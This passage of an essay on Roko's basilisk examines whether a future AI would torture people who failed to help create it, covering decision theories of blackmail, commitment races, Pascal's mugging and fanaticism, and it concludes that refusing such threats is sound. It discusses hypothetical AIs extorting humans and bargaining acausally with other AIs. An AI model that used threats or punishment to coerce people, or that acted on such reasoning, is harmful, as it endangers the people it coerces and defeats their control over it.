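An AI might also have an ordinary causal reason to punish people for the past. The article in The Conversation suggests that torturing those who opposed or resisted the AI's creation would help to deter insurrection. Human rulers have made examples of old enemies for this purpose, and the reasoning requires no unusual decision theory. But this deters only people who are alive at the time and might rebel, and a ruler who wants to discourage them will punish rebels or people who look likely to rebel. Punishing someone for having kept too much of their salary in 2010 would show potential rebels very little about how to avoid punishment. The single superintelligence in Roko's story, which runs the world alone, would also have few rebels to fear.

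A stronger repair of the argument relies on the people who build the AI instead of the AI's reasoning. Suppose that some engineers set out to build a machine that will punish everyone who did not help to build it. Because they gave it that goal, it will carry out the punishment whether or not doing so is useful, and it has no motive to bluff. The engineers know what it will do because they designed it, and everybody else can find out by asking them or reading about the project. Someone who expects them to succeed has a reason to help, much as someone might join a revolution because they expect the winners to shoot those who stayed at home. This version avoids all three obstacles that Yudkowsky described, as well as the conflict with benevolence, since nobody claims that this machine is benevolent.

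The remaining problem is one of coordination among people. If each engineer believes that the others will build the machine, each is safer helping than abstaining, and they may all end up building something that none of them wants. Nobody has a reason to start if each believes that the others will leave it alone. Either set of beliefs can sustain itself once it exists. People who ignore the idea would come to fear each other enough to act on it only if many capable people settled on the same peculiar and menacing design, when they could be working on a machine that makes them rich or cures diseases. Expecting somebody to build a superintelligence is not a reason to expect this particular one.

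The engineers who are about to succeed also face a choice much like the AI's. Their helpers have done the work, nobody else is going to finish a rival machine first, and the punishments will now gain them nothing. If they have enough control over the machine's goals to make it punish the right people, they can also make it punish no one. They might still include the punishments out of spite or fanaticism, or because they felt bound by a promise. But then the danger comes from a group of people who are openly threatening others. That threat requires no theory of acausal blackmail to explain, and the authorities could deal with it as they would with any other extortion.

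In one variant of the human-built version, the target is another AI. The LessWrong post *Could Roko's basilisk acausally bargain with a paperclip maximizer?* asks how people might design a basilisk that would save humanity by influencing AIs with other goals. A paperclip maximizer, the forum's stock example of such an AI, cares only about making paperclips. One commenter saw a resemblance to "AI deterrence", which Rolf Nelson proposed in 2007. Here a superintelligence has to predict what a human-built machine will do, and it is far better placed to do so than a donor in 2010 was to predict a superintelligence's plans. Another commenter expected that it would always be a mistake to give acausal considerations much weight in real decisions, because the answer depends on comparing very small probabilities with little evidence for any of them.

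People who worry about the human-built version can do something about it, because it depends on what people choose to build. Owlmirror proposed that everyone commit to developing and funding only AI that refuses to torture. Roko asked for something similar in 2010.

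## Should a rational person give in to such a threat?

Suppose that the AI would follow through, and that a donor in 2010 could foresee this as clearly as Alice foresees what Bob will do. Roko's argument still needs its last premise, that people who foresee the threat do better to comply than to refuse. The case for complying with a threat that is certain to come true is that losing some money is better than torture. But the AI has a reason to punish refusal only if people give in to threats of this kind, so how the donor responds to such threats helps determine whether she faces one.

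### When a threat pays

Suppose a threatener gains *G* if the target complies and loses *C* by punishing her if she refuses. Let *p* be the probability that she complies, and assume that she would give nothing without the threat. On average the threat brings in *p* × *G* and costs (1 − *p*) × *C*, so it pays when

*p* > *C* / (*G* + *C*).

Suppose the threatener gains 10 if the target complies and loses 1 if it has to punish her. Making the threat then benefits the threatener on average when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent. Even a target who gives in only one time in ten is worth threatening, since the threatener gains an average of 1 from her compliance and loses only 0.9 from punishing her. If she refuses firmly enough to give in only one time in twenty, the average gain is 0.5 and the average loss is 0.95, so a threatener who knows this will leave her alone.

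The less a threatener loses by punishing, the more reliably a target has to refuse for the threat not to be worth making. Alice's money was worth 100 to Bob, and he would lose 1 by punishing her, so threatening her benefits him on average if she gives in more than one time in 101. If an AI cared so much about its victims that punishing a potential donor was as bad for it as her donation would be good, the threat would benefit it on average only if more than half of the targets gave in.

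The formula counts only compliance that the threat produces. If there is a probability *q* that the target would have given the money anyway, the threatener gains only (*p* − *q*) × *G*, which must exceed (1 − *p*) × *C*.

It also assumes that the threatener can tell how each target will respond. A threatener who can't tell people apart has to threaten everyone or no one, so *p* is the share of the whole group that would give in. If one reader in five would give in, threatening everyone is worthwhile with the figures of 10 and 1, and refusing doesn't protect the other four. Governments likewise jail people for tax evasion even if one citizen would never pay, because most of the others do. A donor who refuses can therefore expect to deter the AI only if it can recognise her as someone who would refuse, or if nearly everyone else would refuse too.

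### Refusal as a policy

Under updateless and functional decision theory, an agent should choose the best rule for responding to a situation, even if following the rule turns out badly on a particular occasion. Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to a case they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her target $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the target wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She can predict the target perfectly, and runs the program only if she foresees that the target will pay.

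Causal and evidential decision theorists both pay when the letter arrives, because they would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000. The blackmailer predicts this, so she runs the program. Before the prediction, both would have paid for a way to commit to refusing. A functional decision theorist would refuse without such a commitment. She compares a world in which people who reason as she does pay, and so receive the letter, with one in which they refuse, and so never receive it. She prefers the second, so the blackmailer predicts that she would refuse and doesn't run the program.

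If the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes, a person who refuses may receive the letter anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the blackmailer wrongly expects payment 0.09 per cent of the time. Refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, which is still less than $1,000, so the functional decision theorist refuses even with the letter in her hand. If the error rate rises above 0.1 per cent, she pays. (The paper gives 0.011 per cent as a rate at which she would pay, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average, so this is probably a slip for 0.11.)

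Functional decision theory does not recommend refusing every threat. Refusing is the better policy only if the threatener rarely punishes refusers by mistake, and the larger the harm is compared with the demand, the rarer those mistakes must be. If the harm is a billion times worse than meeting the demand, refusing is better only if fewer than one refuser in a billion suffers by mistake. This matters for the basilisk because Roko's "living hell" is vastly worse than losing one's disposable income. Logical decision theory tells you to ignore blackmail only if refusing makes punishment sufficiently unlikely, though people sometimes describe this advice as unconditional.

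The same reasoning distinguishes blackmail from fair trade. The driver in the desert and the blackmailer both want $1,000, and both act on a prediction of whether they will get it. But the traveller who pays the driver is better off than if the driver had never come along, while the target who pays the blackmailer is worse off than if the blackmailer had never existed. An agent who chooses policies can therefore pay the driver and refuse the blackmailer without a special rule about blackmail. In his angry comment under Roko's post, Yudkowsky called it an "obvious equilibrium" to accept every acausal trade that benefits both sides and ignore every attempt at acausal blackmail. He added that nobody could yet prove this formally.

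Yudkowsky and Soares describe another kind of extortion that works only on evidential decision theorists. A homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor who knows the truth writes to her asking for $1,000. He explains that he sent the letter only because either the rumour is false and she will pay, or the rumour is true and she will not. An evidential decision theorist pays, because paying would be proof that she has no termites. Causal and functional decision theorists refuse, because paying has no effect on the termites. Someone would be making the same mistake as the evidential decision theorist if they gave money because giving would be a sign that the future AI is kind, even though it would not affect which AI people build.

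### The ultimatum game

Refusing outright can be wasteful when there is something to share. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects. If she rejects, neither gets anything. Suppose the first player demands $6 for himself and she thinks an equal split is fair. She gives up $4 by rejecting the offer, but if she accepts every offer, he has no reason to stop at $6.

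Yudkowsky's solution is for her to accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demander then averages slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5, so he does no better than if he had asked for $5. She gets $4 whenever she accepts, or about $3.33 on average. If he demands $9, she accepts with a probability slightly below 5/9, and he again averages just under $5. She averages only about 56 cents from such an offer, but she would get nothing if she always rejected it.

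Her answer depends on what he asks for, not on how stubborn he is, so it makes no difference whether he committed to the demand before she had thought about it. But he has to know or foresee how she will respond, or he has no reason to ask for less. Another drawback is that some deals fail because the two honestly disagree about what is fair. If he sincerely believes he deserves $6, about one deal in six fails, though neither meant to exploit the other.

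The same method, applied to the game of chicken, shows why it matters how much carrying out a threat would hurt the person who makes it. Suppose each driver would get an average payoff of 2 if they tossed a coin to decide who swerves. A driver who refuses to swerve gets 5 if the other swerves and loses 100 if they crash. If the other swerves 97 per cent of the time, the driver who refuses averages 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, which is less than the coin toss would give him. The other driver can swerve almost every time without rewarding his refusal, because a crash hurts him so much.

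Roko's AI would lose much less by carrying out its threat. It also has no fair claim to money obtained by threatening torture, so it should not gain from the threat on average. With the earlier figures of 10 and 1, the donor can ensure this by giving in less than one time in eleven. She need not give in at all, and unlike the player in the ultimatum game, she does not lose $4 by refusing.

### When the threat has already arrived

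Most philosophers who work on decision theory do not accept functional decision theory. Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on it for a philosophy journal. He recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected the paper. He later published parts of his report in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), a later account published in a leading journal, Levinstein and Soares argued that the theory solves counterexamples to both causal and evidential decision theory.

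Schwarz asks the reader to imagine having done something that would ruin them if it became public. A blackmailer who is extremely good at predicting people, but not infallible, demands a single payment of $1. The reader knows that nothing like this will happen to them again, so refusing cannot build a useful reputation. Schwarz thinks anyone in this position should obviously pay. Under functional decision theory, the reader should refuse, because people who refuse are unlikely to receive such demands. Schwarz asks how that is relevant to someone who has already received one and can no longer avoid being blackmailed.

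Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that people who refuse do better overall, because blackmailers seldom approach them. Schwarz accepts that purely selfish people might do better over a lifetime by following functional decision theory. But among people who have received the demand, those who pay do far better. He thinks a theory of rational choice should advise people about the situation they are actually in.

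A defender of the theory, quoted in the comments under Schwarz's post, suggests that the person reading the demand may not be real. She may be the version of the target that the blackmailer is imagining to predict what the target will do, in which case her refusal prevents the real blackmail. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. The defender's argument has some force if the blackmailer predicts people by running simulations detailed enough to have experiences, but not if the blackmailer just knows the target's temperament, because that kind of prediction doesn't create anyone who could wonder whether they are real.

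The philosopher Will MacAskill gives a more extreme example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). You must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you and put the bomb in the left box only if she expected you to take the right one. She left a note saying she expected you to take the right box, and she was wrong in only one of every trillion trillion predictions. You are the last person in the universe, so no one will learn from what you do. Under functional decision theory, you should take the left box even though you can see the bomb in it.

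Before the prediction, always taking the left box was an excellent policy. It saves $100 in all but one case in a trillion trillion, and the risk is worth taking unless burning to death is at least a trillion trillion times worse than losing $100. But now you can see the bomb in the left box, and MacAskill holds that when you know for certain what each option will bring, you should take the better one. He considers any theory that violates this principle implausible. Some defenders of functional decision theory accept that you should still take the left box and say that you have been extraordinarily unlucky.

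Neither side has an argument that the other must accept, as Schwarz admits about his own example. Both agree that somebody who can bind herself before the blackmailer makes a prediction should bind herself to refuse, because this will cause the blackmailer to leave her alone. They disagree only about a person who has failed to do this and now holds the letter. A reader of Roko's post is not in that position, because the AI doesn't exist yet. Even a causal decision theorist can therefore see some value in resolving now not to give in, if the AI will later take her resolve into account.

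Roko's argument also depends on the AI and its targets reasoning differently. Under causal decision theory, a donor who is certain of punishment should pay, but a rational AI would have no reason to punish anyone for the past. Under functional decision theory, the AI might have a reason to follow through, but the donor may also have a reason to refuse. The threat is most likely to succeed if the AI sticks to its policies after the fact and the person considers only the consequences of the present act. This combination is possible, since people don't all reason alike, but a donor who accepts the theory that makes the AI dangerous also has her best reason to resist.

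Another of Schwarz's examples suggests that a rational AI might not carry out the threat. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory advised against having children, he would probably never have been born, so it recommends having them even though he will be miserable. Schwarz finds this absurd, because the man already exists. Roko's AI would be reasoning in much the same way if it already existed and tortured people to secure its own creation.

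MacAskill also doubts that functional decision theory gives definite answers. A predictor who knew only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two could still predict better than chance. But she would not be running anything like your reasoning, so under the theory her success would count as a mere correlation. The same problem affects blackmail. If a blackmailer chooses her targets by nationality, a Scot's private resolve to refuse does not make her less likely to threaten him, and on this reading the theory implies that he should pay once she does.

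Whether two machines are running the same algorithm may depend on how we interpret their symbols. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It is doing the same sums as ours if the sign means the opposite there, and different sums if the sign means the same. He argues that nothing in the machines themselves determines which description is right. If so, there may be no fact about whether an AI's policy and a donor's prediction depend on the same reasoning. That would weaken the logical case for refusing, but it would weaken the AI's case for punishing at least as much.

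### Who commits first

If an agent can commit itself to refusing threats, another can commit to carrying them out whatever the target does. In the game of chicken, a driver who puts on a blindfold wins only if the other driver sees it and hasn't already put one on, so each has a reason to hurry. A driver may even have a reason to commit before finding out what the other has done, because she might learn something that would make it sensible to give way. This is called a commitment race, and it can end with two agents committed to incompatible demands and doing enormous harm by acting on them.

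Yudkowsky thinks such races to commit first happen only between agents who respond foolishly to someone who seems committed. In the ultimatum game, the player he describes gives the same answer to a demand for $6 whether or not the other player committed to it beforehand, so the other player gains nothing by committing first.

But a threatener can use the same argument. He can decide to punish anyone who refuses, even people who never give in to threats, reasoning that if he spared stubborn people, everybody would become stubborn. The target and the threatener each want the other to adapt. Choosing policies instead of individual acts doesn't by itself settle which of them should, since both can do it. If neither gives way, the target suffers a punishment that gains the threatener nothing, which is the worst outcome for both.

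A target's best response also depends on whether she thinks she faces a threat or a natural event. If a boulder rolls towards your car, you swerve, because the boulder will keep rolling whatever kind of driver you are. But if somebody pushed the boulder because he expected you to swerve, your policy of swerving caused him to push it. This gives a threatener a motive to disguise his threats as natural events, or to send a messenger with no authority to negotiate. Swerving for every boulder encourages people to push more of them, but a target who never swerves will eventually be hit by a natural one.

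Soares expects a superintelligence to refuse threats from people, even those who seem mad enough to carry out their threats for no benefit. If it gave in to them, others would have a reason to make themselves equally mad. But he acknowledges that this depends on which agents it is likely to meet. If most of them would punish refusal whatever the effect, and few would exploit compliance, giving in could be the better policy. His fairly strong guess is that the real world is different.

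The donor in Roko's story can commit several decades before the AI can. If committing first were all that mattered, she could resolve never to donate, and the AI would later find that punishing her could not have worked. An updateless AI might disregard her earlier commitment by choosing its policy as if it had not yet learned what she resolved. But she can also choose her policy without regard to what the AI will do. People who expect threats have a reason to support each other by refusing, because each refusal makes it less profitable to threaten the rest, but this doesn't prove that refusing is the better policy.

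No one has shown formally how this contest should end. An equilibrium is a set of policies from which no agent can gain by changing its own alone. Nobody has defined an equilibrium without blackmail precisely enough to prove that agents using logical decision theory would reach it, nor has anyone proved that such agents would give in. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of their theory that chooses whole policies, but their paper mostly uses a simpler one that chooses single acts. They say the difference seems to matter only in problems with several agents, which include blackmail. The theory also lacks an account of what depends on an agent's reasoning. Schwarz thinks this gap is very serious, because supposing that a mathematical function gives an output it does not give is supposing a contradiction, from which anything follows in ordinary logic.

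### What counts as a threat

Anyone who adopts a policy of refusing threats needs a way to recognise them. Roughly, a threat is a declared intention to do something harmful that would not be worth doing except for its influence on the target. A blackmailer is making a threat if publishing the secret would leave him worse off and he plans to do it only to influence his target. A bank that warns a borrower to pay her mortgage or lose her house is not making a threat in this sense, because it can recover its money by selling the house. It would want to repossess after a default even if the warning had no influence on her, so a borrower who ignores the warning on principle will lose her home.

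To apply this definition, we have to know what the other party would have done if they could not have influenced the target. In the desert, we assume that the driver would have driven past, so his offer to take the traveller to the city for $1,000 is a trade. But suppose he had a duty to rescue her and would have done so for nothing if she had clearly had no money. Then the same offer is a threat to withhold a rescue she was entitled to. People who disagree about what he owed her will therefore also disagree about whether refusing him is brave or suicidal.

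Some variants of the basilisk are ambiguous in the same way. For example, an AI might give a better life to people who helped to create it and leave everyone else alone. This is a reward, and resembles a trade, if the AI would otherwise have given nobody anything, but it is a penalty for not helping if the AI would otherwise have given everyone the better life. Roko's own version is clearly a threat. Torture is worse than any treatment the donor could have expected from an AI that wasn't trying to influence her, and the AI gains nothing from it except whatever influence the prospect of torture had in 2010.

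### A person who may give in

The policies in these examples belong to agents who always do what their theory recommends. A person can understand functional decision theory and still send the money because she is frightened. One commenter on the post *Worrying less about acausal extortion* similarly distinguishes understanding a decision theory, even in detail, from implementing it. The commenter meant to reassure readers that learning how acausal threats are supposed to work doesn't by itself make them vulnerable to such threats. But the distinction also means that reading about the merits of refusal doesn't ensure that a person will always refuse.

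A small chance that a reader will give in doesn't by itself make her worth threatening, even if the AI could punish her with very little effort. The AI gains only from the difference that its policy makes, which is *p* − *q* in the earlier formula. A reader frightened by a forum post would give just as much if the AI were never going to punish anyone, so for her *p* and *q* are equal. Giving in may cost her money, but it doesn't give the AI a reason to carry out the threat.

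Giving in once also doesn't commit her to giving in again. She can't recover the money, but she can still refuse from now on. Roko's suggestion that the AI would be especially keen to punish people who respond to threats could make someone feel that a single donation has made them a permanent target. But if the AI wants to influence what people do, it gains nothing by punishing a change of mind that its policy did nothing to prevent.

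People can also refuse a threat without settling the dispute between causal and functional decision theory. Schwarz points out that a causal decision theorist who is vengeful or proud will refuse to pay a blackmailer because she would rather be exposed than submit. Blackmailers who know this will tend to avoid her, just as they avoid a functional decision theorist. Similarly, a person who finds it degrading to obey a threat of torture already has a motive to refuse that requires no calculation. Few people would hold out if the torturer were in the room, but nobody has to face the AI in person while deciding whether to donate.

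*Worrying less about acausal extortion* argues that such threats do not work on humans, and that even if there were risky exceptions, thinking about them would presumably do more harm than good. The first claim is stronger than anyone has proved, and the second would be poor advice if careful study could reveal a precaution that people would otherwise miss. But a person can refuse without a detailed picture of the AI, and studying its possible motives would mainly help someone looking for a reason to obey. A target who knows nothing about what a threatener stands to gain or lose can't work out how often she could safely give in, so the simplest policy that doesn't reward threats is never to give in.

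A person can refuse the threat and still support work on AI. A donor who gave 5 per cent of her income before she read Roko's post can keep giving 5 per cent afterwards, because the threat is not her reason for giving it. She would be giving in only if she gave more out of fear of the punishment. If she cut her donations to prove that nobody could blackmail her, the threat would still determine how much she gave.

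## Does a tiny chance of an enormous punishment justify complying?

A policy of refusing threats can't rule out punishment altogether, so someone could still argue for complying as a precaution. They can accept that the basilisk is almost certainly wrong, since nobody may ever build such an AI, and the AI might not carry out its threat anyway. But nobody can show that the chance of punishment is exactly zero. The punishment could be unimaginably long, and giving some money to AI research costs little by comparison, so giving the money seems prudent. Objections to Roko's premises don't easily defeat this argument, because most of them only make the punishment less likely, and people who make the argument already accept that it is very unlikely.

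### From Pascal's wager to Pascal's mugging

Blaise Pascal used similar reasoning about God in the seventeenth century. To find the expected value of an option, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. If believing in God costs worldly pleasures worth *c* and brings an infinite reward with probability *p*, the expected value of believing is

*p* × ∞ − *c* = ∞

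as long as *p* is above zero. One chance in a trillion is therefore as good a reason to believe as one chance in two. Versions of the basilisk in which the torture never ends have the same form, with an infinite loss for refusing in place of an infinite reward.

Finite punishments can cause the same trouble as infinite ones, as Yudkowsky (2007) showed in *Pascal's Mugging*, three years before Roko's post. He imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes. 3^^^^3 is far larger again, but still finite.

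The stranger's story is extremely improbable, but its probability shrinks far more slowly than the number in the threat grows. In Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, the probability of a hypothesis halves with every binary digit added to the shortest program that describes it. A very short program can describe 3^^^^3, so adding that number to the threat makes it only slightly less probable. Yudkowsky gives the example of a fraction written as a decimal point, enough zeros to fill the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by this fraction still leaves pretty much 3^^^^3.

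The same thing happens with smaller numbers. Suppose a reader of Roko's post sees a one-in-a-billion chance that an AI will punish her for not giving money by torturing her for a million years. Each time someone describes a punishment a million times longer, she finds it a thousand times less likely.

| Length of torture | Probability | Expected torture |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 years | 10^−9 | About 9 hours |
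| 10^12 years | 10^−12 | 1 year |
| 10^18 years | 10^−15 | 1,000 years |
| 10^24 years | 10^−18 | 1,000,000 years |

In the last row, she considers the threat a billion times less likely than the first, but the expected torture has grown a billionfold. If she goes by expected value, whoever tells the story can get her to give up anything she has by adding zeros to the amount of torture.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents the problem as a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun offers Pascal a deal. Pascal's wallet holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to him. The mugger claims to have magic powers, and Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep any promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for the wallet. Pascal would give up one happy day for an expected 100. He can find no flaw in the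 mathematics, so he hands over his wallet.

Yudkowsky worried more about machines than about people. He thought a person would laugh at the stranger, but an AI that worked strictly by such calculations might sacrifice the Earth because of an absurd threat. He wrote that he would "sooner question my grasp of 'rationality'" than pay, and admitted that he had no satisfactory solution.

One reply is to adopt a policy of ignoring blackmail. The LessWrong post *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* points out that this works against Yudkowsky's mugger, who makes a threat, but not against Bostrom's, who offers a reward. The policy also doesn't fully answer the fallback argument, because the AI might punish refusers by mistake or out of malice, or the case for refusing might be wrong. None of these possibilities has a probability of exactly zero, so the arithmetic needs a separate answer.

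### Rival AIs

Pascal considered only one of many possible gods. Another is the one Yudkowsky calls "Professor God", who admits only atheists to heaven. Similarly, some AIs might punish people for helping. An AI trying to discourage extortion might punish people who gave in to it, because giving in rewards extortion. An AI from one laboratory might punish the people who funded its rivals.

Let *a* be the probability that an AI will punish the reader if she refuses, and *b* the probability that one will punish her if she helps. If both punishments are of size *S* and helping costs *c*, she should help only if

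(*a* − *b*) × *S* > *c*.

When *S* is enormous, the better choice depends almost entirely on whether *a* is larger than *b*. If both punishments are infinite, she has to subtract infinity from infinity, which is undefined. Yudkowsky accepts that rival gods defeat the original wager in this way, but he doubts that finite stakes would cancel so neatly. If *S* is 10^18 years, *a* is 1.1 × 10^−15 and *b* is 1.0 × 10^−15, refusing carries 100 more years of expected torture than complying, even though the two probabilities differ by only 10^−16.

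Readers of Yudkowsky's post argued about whether there is any such difference. One commenter said that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might also cause vast suffering, if strange enough beings are running our world as a simulation. Nobody worries about this, because typing those letters is just as likely to prevent the suffering. Another replied that the mugger is different because he has said what he will do, and people keep their word more often than chance. A third doubted that this holds for someone who either isn't human or has begun with an outrageous lie.

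The basilisk argument is weaker than the mugger's on this point because the AI hasn't said anything. Roko's post is evidence of what a person in 2010 could imagine, and a person can just as easily imagine an AI that punishes helpers. The AI that punishes refusers is famous because Roko wrote about it, but that doesn't affect what anyone will build. So a reader has no good reason to think that *a* is larger than *b*, though she can't show that they are exactly equal.

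This reply raises a problem, because every other choice also involves strange possibilities with vast stakes. Suppose the *n*th possible AI has a probability of 1/2^*n* and stakes of 4^*n*, and the AIs alternately favour helping and refusing. They contribute 2, −4, 8, −16 and so on to the sum, so the running total goes 2, −2, 6, −10 and swings ever more widely without settling. Someone who insisted on finishing such calculations before acting could never make even everyday decisions. To avoid both the basilisk and paralysis, she has to ignore remote possibilities when she can't tell which choice they favour. That seems sensible, but it is an extra rule that doesn't follow from expected value theory.

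### Probabilities that fall as the stakes rise

Bostrom's Pascal is less gullible earlier in the dialogue. He thinks there may be one chance in 1,000 that the mugger would bring him 100 livres, but a much smaller chance that the mugger would bring 20,000, because he doubts that the man has so much money. In *Counting on numbers*, a reply to Bostrom, Baumann (2009) remarks that the mugger doesn't object to this reasoning.

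If the probability of a punishment always falls at least as fast as its size grows, threatening a larger one does not raise the expected punishment. In the table, the reader would have to cut the probability by a factor of a million each time instead of a thousand. The expected torture would then stay at nine hours in every row, and whether it was worth complying to avoid that would depend on how likely she thought the shortest punishment was.

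There are reasons to expect the probability of a punishment to fall steeply as its claimed size grows. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post noted that a liar can exaggerate as much as he likes, so a number too large to check or even imagine provides no information. The AI would also gain little by making the punishment longer, because someone who would ignore the prospect of a million years of torture is unlikely to give in at a trillion. Roko gave no figure, and people who retell the story can choose any length they like.

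But a rule that lowers a threat's probability as its stakes rise can lead to absurd beliefs. Yudkowsky considered assigning lower probabilities to hypotheses that require very large computations, such as simulating 3^^^^3 people. He objected that by this standard we should perhaps believe that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, because a backdrop takes less computing than real galaxies. The economist Robin Hanson suggested instead that when vast numbers of people are at stake, it is correspondingly unlikely that one particular stranger controls their fate. Yudkowsky later replied that a person who followed this rule would have to deny that she could affect so many people, even if she had overwhelming evidence. Hanson's rule also gives little help against the basilisk, because it depends on the number of people at stake and the basilisk threatens one person for a very long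 time.

### A limit on how bad anything can be

Perhaps the mistake is to let badness grow without limit. Suppose no outcome can be more than a trillion times as bad as losing the money. Then avoiding a threat with a probability of 10^−15 is worth at most a thousandth of the money. This works only if the limit is low enough. If the limit is 10^20 times as bad as losing the money, the reader should still pay to avoid the worst outcome.

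In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) find it especially hard to believe that there is a floor on how bad an outcome can be, because an extra year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less when many years have come before it. Suppose 10^10 years of torture is already very close to the floor. A person might then have to prefer a 50 per cent chance of 10^80 years of torture to a 50.1 per cent chance of 10^10 years, because the extra years would matter less than the extra 0.1 percentage points of probability.

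An upper limit on value doesn't stop very unlikely possibilities from deciding a choice either. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians can't entirely rule out a conspiracy theory that the past was horrible. One policy would modestly benefit everyone if the past was good, which is almost certain. Another would benefit only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true. The second policy can still rank higher, because if the past was good, the world is already so close to the limit that benefiting everyone adds very little value.

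### Ignoring very small probabilities

Another response is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a letter of 1714, and in 2019 the philosopher Bradley Monton defended a version he called Nicolausian discounting. Monton argues that each of us lives only once, and too briefly to rely on the usual defence of maximising expected value, which is that people who do it fare better in the long run. A person who ignored a new risk of one in 10^15 every day for eighty years would have about one chance in 34 billion of ever suffering for it.

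*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) answers that this objection has less force in ethics, because many people make moral decisions and some of their long shots can succeed. But Wilkinson grants that it seems quite appropriate for a person to care about how her own life actually goes. That concession matters here because the basilisk mostly appeals to the hearer's fear for herself.

The rule is still hard to state. A person could die in a car crash in countless different ways, each with a probability below any reasonable threshold. If she ignored each one, she would never wear a seat belt. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ranking outcomes from worst to best and giving almost no weight to those at either end whose combined probability is below the threshold. But then a slight change in probability near the threshold matters far too much. Saving 10^80 lives with a probability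 just below it would be no better than saving one life with a probability just above it.

We also can't rely on our feelings to find the threshold. Wilkinson cites an experiment in which people wouldn't pay anything to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. This suggests that people ignore some risks they shouldn't, though it doesn't show that it is wrong to ignore one chance in 10^15.

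### The case for fanaticism

Every reply so far has a drawback, and some philosophers think we should accept the result of the arithmetic instead, a position called fanaticism. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, states it for bad outcomes as well as good ones. The version for bad outcomes is that for every bad outcome, there is some disaster so extreme that even a tiny chance of it is worse.

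Beckstead and Thomas use an example to show why the position is hard to escape. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1 per cent, so each looks like a good deal. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of getting 10^50,000 years, and dies that night. We have to accept one of three conclusions. Either some exchange was a bad deal, however much it increased the prize, or the last ticket really was better than the first, or a series of improvements can fail to add up to an improvement.

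If the exchanges involve torture instead of happy life, each one looks bad. The person should then prefer a certain year of torture to a one-in-10^21 chance of a sufficiently long term of torture. The fallback argument's conclusion therefore follows without assuming that expected value is the right guide.

Wilkinson also argues from uncertainty about the past. Suppose a woman thinks that saving one life for certain is at least as good as a tiny chance of saving any number of lives, however large. She judges outcomes by the total value of everything that ever happens, and she doesn't know how well life went in the Indus Valley 4,000 years ago. If her uncertainty is large enough and of the right kind, the gamble is at least as likely as the safe option to reach every possible total, and more likely to reach some, so it is hard to deny that the gamble is better. But she also knows that if archaeologists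 told her exactly how well life went there, she would no longer think the gamble better, whatever they had found. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, argues similarly that nobody can reject fanaticism in every case without giving up one of three very plausible principles, though he needs more contentious premises to argue for even a weak version of fanaticism.

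Fanaticism has problems too. Imagine a gamble that pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on, so that its expected value is infinite. Whatever a fanatic's ticket for this gamble pays, they would rather have a new ticket, even though the two tickets were equally good before the draw. Beckstead and Thomas also imagine that our descendants are nearly certain that nobody can create infinite value. If these descendants were fanatics, they would probably devote almost all their resources to looking for a way to create it instead of building a utopia. Beckstead and Thomas don't choose between these positions, and call the result a paradox.

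Even a fanatic has no reason to obey the basilisk. In Wilkinson's main example, a donor has $2,000 and can either save one person from malaria or fund speculative research with a tiny chance of creating infinitely many blissful lives. The example includes no equally likely chance that the research will destroy infinitely many blissful lives. Roko's reader cannot rule out such a chance when giving money to appease an AI. A fanatic would also have to compare the basilisk with every other long shot, because money spent on one cannot go to the others. Beckstead and Thomas suggest that people who care about vast or infinite stakes may do best to promote the survival and flourishing of future generations. That could be a reason, unrelated to torture, to reduce existential risk.

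### Ordinary risks and warnings about AI

Precautions against unlikely disasters can still make sense. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people routinely insure against risks of one in a million or act to prevent them. Fire records show roughly how often houses burn down, and there is no comparable reason to think that buying insurance makes a fire more likely. A seat belt occasionally traps someone in a burning car, but accident statistics show that seat belts save far more people than they kill. Evidence shows how large these risks are and which actions reduce them, but it doesn't show how likely the basilisk's punishment is or whether complying would make it less likely.

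Critics of warnings about AI often call them Pascalian too. The same forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging* objects that people sometimes use the term for anything with high stakes, when it also requires a very small probability. Many of those who warn that AI could kill everyone put the chance at several per cent or more. At 5 per cent, the expected number of deaths among the eight billion people now alive is 400 million, without counting future generations. A person who takes that figure seriously can justify acting on it without astronomical numbers. The basilisk depends entirely on such numbers, since nobody would pay a penny to avoid a 10^−15 chance of ten years in prison.

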